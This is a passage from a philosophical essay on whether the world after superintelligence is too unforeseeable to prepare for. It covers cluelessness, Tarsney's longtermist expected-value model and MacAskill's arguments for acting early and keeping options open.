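The argument depends on the strong opacity claim, because the weak claim allows some foresight, and even a little can be enough to act on. Suppose a treaty has a 51% chance of making the world after superintelligence better and a 49% chance of making it worse by the same amount. This forecast is barely better than a coin flip and removes only about 0.0003 bits of uncertainty. But if the improvement would be worth a thousand times what the treaty costs, the treaty's expected benefit is 20 times its cost. It would be hard, though, to know that the two-point difference is real.

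The argument also confuses foreseeing a world with comparing two acts. To choose between acts, we only need to know which is likely to turn out better, and we can ignore whatever their outcomes have in common. Parents who teach a child to read can't foresee what she will read or what work she will do, but they have good reason to think that reading will help her. Suppose the value of the future could be anywhere from −1,000 to +1,000, and some act would add 1 to it in every case. We would know almost nothing about the future and still know that we should do the act. Real acts are rarely so dependable, but the example shows that uncertainty about the world doesn't by itself make a choice impossible.

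If the strong claim is true, we cannot make even these comparisons. No act would look better than any other in its effects on the world after superintelligence, which raises the question of whether it makes sense to keep working on anything related to the transition.

### What else the argument rules out

In 1998, Bostrom objected that anyone convinced of the strong claim would have "no reason to try to make the singularity happen in a desirable way." Work on making superintelligence safe is done before it arrives, but its purpose is to keep people alive and free afterwards. Nobody could work towards that goal if it were impossible to aim for any outcome after superintelligence.

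This reply doesn't refute the strong claim. Someone who believes the claim could consistently give up on safety and spend the money on things that bring benefits sooner. But few people do this. Most of those who call the future unknowable still worry that a careless transition could end with machines killing everyone, so they are already making a forecast.

In a 2025 Forethought essay on lasting effects, MacAskill made a related argument against milder sceptics, who care about the very long run but think the effects of most acts "wash out" over time. They make an exception for human extinction because it is permanent, so they recommend working on survival and leaving the quality of the future alone. MacAskill replies that this reasoning doesn't support one of their usual priorities, preventing an AI takeover. Machines that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a civilisation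 of their own, so to say that a takeover is bad in the long run, the sceptics have to judge that this civilisation would be worse than ours. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow that judgement while refusing to judge whether American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better future.

One possible reason is that Americans and Chinese are both human and share many basic wants, so their futures might resemble each other more than either resembles one that machines chose. MacAskill replies that futures under human control probably also differ enormously in value. The sceptics could still say that they have some evidence about takeover and none about the two countries. But they would then be defending a specific comparison on the evidence, and could no longer rely on a general rule that nobody can judge such things.

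### Whether survival is good in almost any future

The sceptics can answer that valuing survival requires no such judgement, because survival is valuable in almost any future. This is plainly right for people now alive. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, nearly all of whom want to live, and we don't need to know anything about the year 3000 to count that as a disaster.

The claim that survival is good is less secure over the long run. If the future were equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, raising the chance of having a future would be worth nothing on average. So anyone who claims that survival is good in the long run is predicting that good futures outweigh bad ones. Some evidence supports this prediction, since people with more power over their surroundings usually make them more to their own liking. A future under a cruel dictator would be an exception, and so might one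 in which competition had eliminated whatever people once enjoyed.

MacAskill adds that extinction may not leave our part of the universe empty. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably build a civilisation on Earth eventually. Even if none did, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle the region at around 50%. If both chances are 50%, the region stays empty in only a quarter of cases. Someone who has no idea whether the replacements would be better or worse than us should then value the long-run effects of survival about 75% less than if there were no replacements. These probabilities are guesses, and the grabby aliens model would give a higher chance of aliens arriving over a long enough period. Even so, the long-run case for survival depends heavily on judging that human descendants would do better than whoever took their place.

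### Cluelessness

Philosophers use the word "cluelessness" for having no rational basis for judging whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler, which the bandit could not have known. Lenman argued that we are all in the bandit's position. Saving or ending a life changes who meets whom and which children are born, and these changes spread until they affect nearly everyone, so the effects we can foresee are a tiny part of the total. Lenman was arguing against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences, rather than against sparing people.

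Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) distinguishes two cases. She calls the first simple cluelessness and considers it harmless. If you help someone across the road, you slightly delay a few drivers, and this may change which children they have. One of those children's descendants might be a tyrant, but you are just as likely to have prevented one. You have no more reason to expect harm than good, so the unknown effects cancel on average and you can decide by the effects you foresee.

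Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when there are real reasons to expect both good and bad long-run effects, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, paying for bed nets against malaria saves children's lives. It may also change the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments don't cancel out just because we can't tell which are stronger.

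Preparing for superintelligence looks like a complex case, because the same measure could help or do harm. Slowing AI down might give people time to make it safe, or it might let a more reckless developer take the lead. Giving machines legal rights might protect any that can suffer, but it might also help machines displace us.

In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen considered people whose evidence supports a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Under the rule he examined, an act is permissible unless some alternative does better on every probability in the range. Suppose an act brings a benefit of 1 now, and in the long run either a gain of 100 or a loss of 100. If the evidence fits any chance of the gain from 45% to 55%, the expected total runs from −9 to +11, so doing it and not doing it are both permissible. Mogensen argued that a donor in this position might have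 no obligation to prefer a leading malaria charity to one that grants wishes to sick children.

This is a much better objection to preparing than the claim that nobody can foresee anything, because it applies directly to the comparison between acts. But it doesn't imply that people should work only on what comes before superintelligence, because that work has unknown long-run effects too. Money spent on schools or hospitals this year changes who is alive and who holds power when superintelligence arrives. If complex cluelessness makes preparing optional, it makes that work optional too.

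To conclude that we shouldn't prepare, someone would have to ignore long-run effects altogether, perhaps because they think we owe more to people we can identify than to the distant future. That is a respectable moral view, but it would apply even if we could foresee everything.

Cluelessness may also shrink as people learn more. In the example, if evidence moved the range to between 50% and 60%, the expected total would be positive at every probability in the range, from +1 to +21, and the rule would then require the act. So complex cluelessness about a treaty or a law is partly a reason to study it.

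### Tarsney's model

Even if we can compare acts, our influence might fade so quickly with time that the distant future should hardly affect our choices. In 1903 the English philosopher G. E. Moore wrote that no one would reasonably be guided by a forecast that went "beyond a few centuries at most." Christian Tarsney quotes this passage in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) and formulates the worry as a calculation. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do in most important choices depends mainly on possible effects on the far future.

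Tarsney compares two ways a charity could spend $1 million. It could fund public health in poor countries, which he estimates would add 10,000 years of healthy life, or it could fund work to reduce the chance that humanity dies out within the next 1,000 years.

His assumption about the second option is deliberately pessimistic. He supposes that if everyone on Earth spent all their working hours for a thousand years on preventing extinction, they would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so it would raise the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 1 in 50 trillion.

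The benefit also has to last. If the money saves humanity and a war wipes it out 5,000 years later, the benefit ends with the war. It also ends if humanity would have died out but another civilisation would have replaced it by then. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events" and assumes that they happen at a constant average rate, r, per year. The value of the second option is then

EV = p · ∫ V(t) · e^(−rt) dt

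where p is the added chance of survival, V(t) is how much better it is in year t for a civilisation to exist than not, and e^(−rt) is the chance that nothing has yet erased the difference. Time starts a thousand years from now.

If people never leave the solar system, V(t) stays constant at about 6 billion years of healthy life per year. Multiplying by p gives about 0.00012 healthy years per year. The difference therefore has to last about 83 million years on average to match the public health programme.

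If people settle other stars, V(t) grows with the cube of time. Tarsney assumes that settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light and that an average star supports 300 million people. The difference then has to last only about 7,400 years on average. Here are the values of the second option at different rates, as multiples of the value of the public health programme:

| Average time before something erases the difference | People stay in the solar system | People settle the stars |
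|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

Nobody knows which row or column is right, but Tarsney argues that we don't need to know. Suppose we think settlement has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and that if it does, the difference has a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting a million years or more. That is a one in a million chance of something worth at least 47 million times as much as the public health programme, so on average it is worth at least 47 times as much. Uncertainty helps the longtermist here because the unlikely cases would be worth so much.

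Many people distrust this kind of reasoning, and Tarsney is uneasy about it too. In the example, the chance that the million dollars makes the difference and that both optimistic assumptions hold is about 1 in 50 billion billion. Someone who ignores chances that small will choose public health. Tarsney calls relying on tiny chances of enormous benefits "fanaticism", and says that philosophers haven't agreed on how to avoid it. He also considers a version in which settlers build computers around stars to run happy simulated minds. Giving this a one in a million chance raises the multiple above 100 billion, but a reviewer told him that the chance might be as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

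The fanaticism depends on his pessimistic estimate of what a million dollars can do. If that money lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 billion, and the solar system one day supported a hundred times as much well-being as the Earth does now, the second option would be better even without settlement, as long as the difference lasted about 170 years on average.

In this model, the strong opacity claim means that p is zero, because no act would change our estimate of what happens later. Anyone who thinks p is even slightly above zero can't dismiss the far future merely because influence fades. But the model assumes that a future with a civilisation is better than one without. It also uses exact probabilities, so it doesn't settle the question for people whose evidence leaves them with a range of estimates that includes both good and bad. Tarsney was testing only whether effects last long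 enough.

Tarsney suspects that preventing extinction does more good in expectation than reforming laws or values, because later generations can undo a reform more easily than they can undo extinction. MacAskill would resist this conclusion, because he expects superintelligence to make laws and values far more durable than they have been. If he is right, the two kinds of work could have similar values of r, and the choice between them would depend on how much each could improve the future.

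### Leaving it to later minds

Another reason not to prepare is that someone better informed will be able to do it later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a sceptic who says that if superintelligence is badly misaligned (pursuing goals its makers didn't intend), it will take over and no other preparation will matter, and if it is aligned, people can ask it to solve their remaining problems. The sceptic concludes that alignment is the only thing to work on now.

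This argument doesn't depend on opacity, and it even conflicts with the strong claim, because it assumes someone will be able to find the answers.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that this argument holds for some problems. There is little point in searching by hand for new drugs if machines will soon do it far better. MacAskill and Moorhouse also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, or for technology that reshapes human desires, since both will probably arrive late in the intelligence explosion. For other problems, they give several reasons why waiting would fail.

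Some problems arise before there is an AI capable of solving them. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country. A later superintelligence might work out how to restore a fair government, but the group would own that superintelligence.

Some solutions take years, even with very good advice. Countries have to negotiate treaties. Officials serve fixed terms, so those in office when superintelligence arrives may have been chosen long before. Early rules can also last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the last significant international agreement on outer space has stayed in force, practically unchanged, for nearly 60 years.

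Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two rivals each have an even chance of being first to superintelligence, and the winner takes everything. Suppose also that the value of a share grows with its square root, so that a quarter of the world's wealth is worth half as much to its owner as all of it. Without an agreement, each can expect a value of 0.5. If they agree that the winner will keep 80% and give the loser 20%, each can expect ½ × (√0.8 + √0.2), or about 0.67. Both should sign. Once one of them has won, signing would reduce the winner's value from 1 to about 0.89, and the winner has no reason to do it. (The agreement also needs some way to hold the winner to it.)

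Finally, work done now can determine who gets help from superintelligence, how soon they get it, and what kind of help it is. Rules about purchasing or privacy might prevent officials from using the best AI advisers when they need them. The advisers might flatter leaders or challenge them, depending on what their makers decided earlier.

In 1998, Damien Broderick, another commentator on Vinge, saw a paradox in postponing the analysis. He wrote that if people put it off because they find the subject too frightening or too silly, they will lose the chance to "keep our hands on the reins." The main difficulty with leaving the analysis to our successors is that, although they will know more than we do, they may have less power to change anything by then.

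Early action isn't always better, because people who set the rules now may set the wrong ones. An early mistake about the rights of machines or the ownership of stars could be as hard to correct as a decision nobody meant to make. MacAskill and Moorhouse also admit that their list of problems must be incomplete, because most of the technologies and ideas produced by an intelligence explosion may be ones nobody has imagined.

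MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend preparing for unknown problems by improving how people make decisions in general. Nobody in 1925 could have prepared specifically for the Cuban Missile Crisis, but an adviser then could have suggested that rival governments keep a direct line open, without knowing what they would need it for. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, among other things, that governments agree in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Without one, each advance might seem too small to justify a response.

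### Keeping options open

A middle option between fixing the rules now and leaving everything until later is to try to make sure that later generations still have a choice. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), another essay by MacAskill, proposes four ways to do this: preventing dictatorships that could use AI to stay in power, delaying the settlement of space, making new global institutions temporary, and slowing the intelligence explosion.

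Delay makes sense when it loses little and people learn a lot in the meantime. Suppose we have to choose between two ways of dividing up the stars, and have a 50% chance of picking the better one today but an 80% chance after twenty years of study. By leaving twenty years later, probes travelling at half the speed of light would lose only about ten of the 4 billion light years within their reach. On these assumptions, waiting is clearly better. The main obstacle is that somebody else might leave first and claim what they reach, so everyone who could leave has to agree to wait.

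Temporary rules are easier to arrange. For example, countries founded Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, under interim agreements. They began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and those came into force four years later. MacAskill says the temporary arrangement helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. He suggests that laws about AI could expire after a fixed amount of computing instead of a fixed number of years, since a twenty-year law would feel like 20,000 years to minds that think a thousand times as fast as we do.

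Slowing the intelligence explosion would give people more time for every decision. A common objection is that if one country slows down, its rival can race ahead. MacAskill replies that governments could move in small steps while watching each other, and that leaders have their own reason to dislike an economy that doubles every six months, since it could easily remove them from power. This works best where cheating is visible, and it is harder to see a rival improving its software than building power stations.

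Some of these measures could eliminate the options they are meant to protect. A country that got far enough ahead to slow down safely might become the dictatorship that MacAskill wants to prevent. Building AI faster in democracies, so that dictatorships don't dominate, could speed up the race. Forethought's essay warns that many of its ideas may be misguided or even harmful.

Keeping options open also relies on a forecast. It makes sense only if the people or machines who choose later will choose better than we would, and will still be able to choose. This is a more modest forecast than predicting what they will choose, and we can give reasons for it. For example, they will have seen more of how superintelligence behaves. But it matters who they are, because they may also be greedier or more frightened than we are, and because options left to a single ruler are not open to anyone else.

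### Whose future counts

How far ahead we have to look depends partly on whom we are trying to help. Someone who cares equally about everyone who will ever live has to consider millions of years or more, while a few decades of foresight might seem enough for someone who cares only about people alive now.

But the world after superintelligence may lie within those decades. When MacAskill wrote, Metaculus gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045. Most people alive today can expect to live until then, and if AGI arrived by that date and superintelligence soon followed, they would spend the rest of their lives in the world that resulted. Preparing only for the time before superintelligence would neglect much of their lives.

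Those lives could also become much longer if AI helps scientists stop ageing, as MacAskill expects. Even without a complete cure, people whose yearly risk of death stayed at that of a ten-year-old in a rich country, roughly 1 in 10,000, would live about 10,000 years on average. They would have a selfish interest in how the stars are divided and whether a bad constitution lasts. Such long lives aren't guaranteed, so this interest counts only in proportion to their probability.

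The case for reducing the risk of extinction may not depend on the distant future. If about 8 billion people each have 40 healthy years left, extinction soon would destroy 320 billion years of healthy life. On Tarsney's pessimistic estimate, spending a million dollars on reducing the risk saves an expected 0.006 of those years, far fewer than the 10,000 that the public health programme adds for the same money. But he also cites a 2017 estimate by Benjamin Todd that $100 billion could cut the risk by one percentage point, or 1 in 10 million for each million dollars. That would save 32,000 years, about three times as many as public health. Tarsney warns against taking any of these numbers too seriously. To match the public health programme, a million dollars would have to cut the risk by about 1 in 32 million, and people could argue about whether it does without forecasting anything beyond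 the lifetimes of those now alive.
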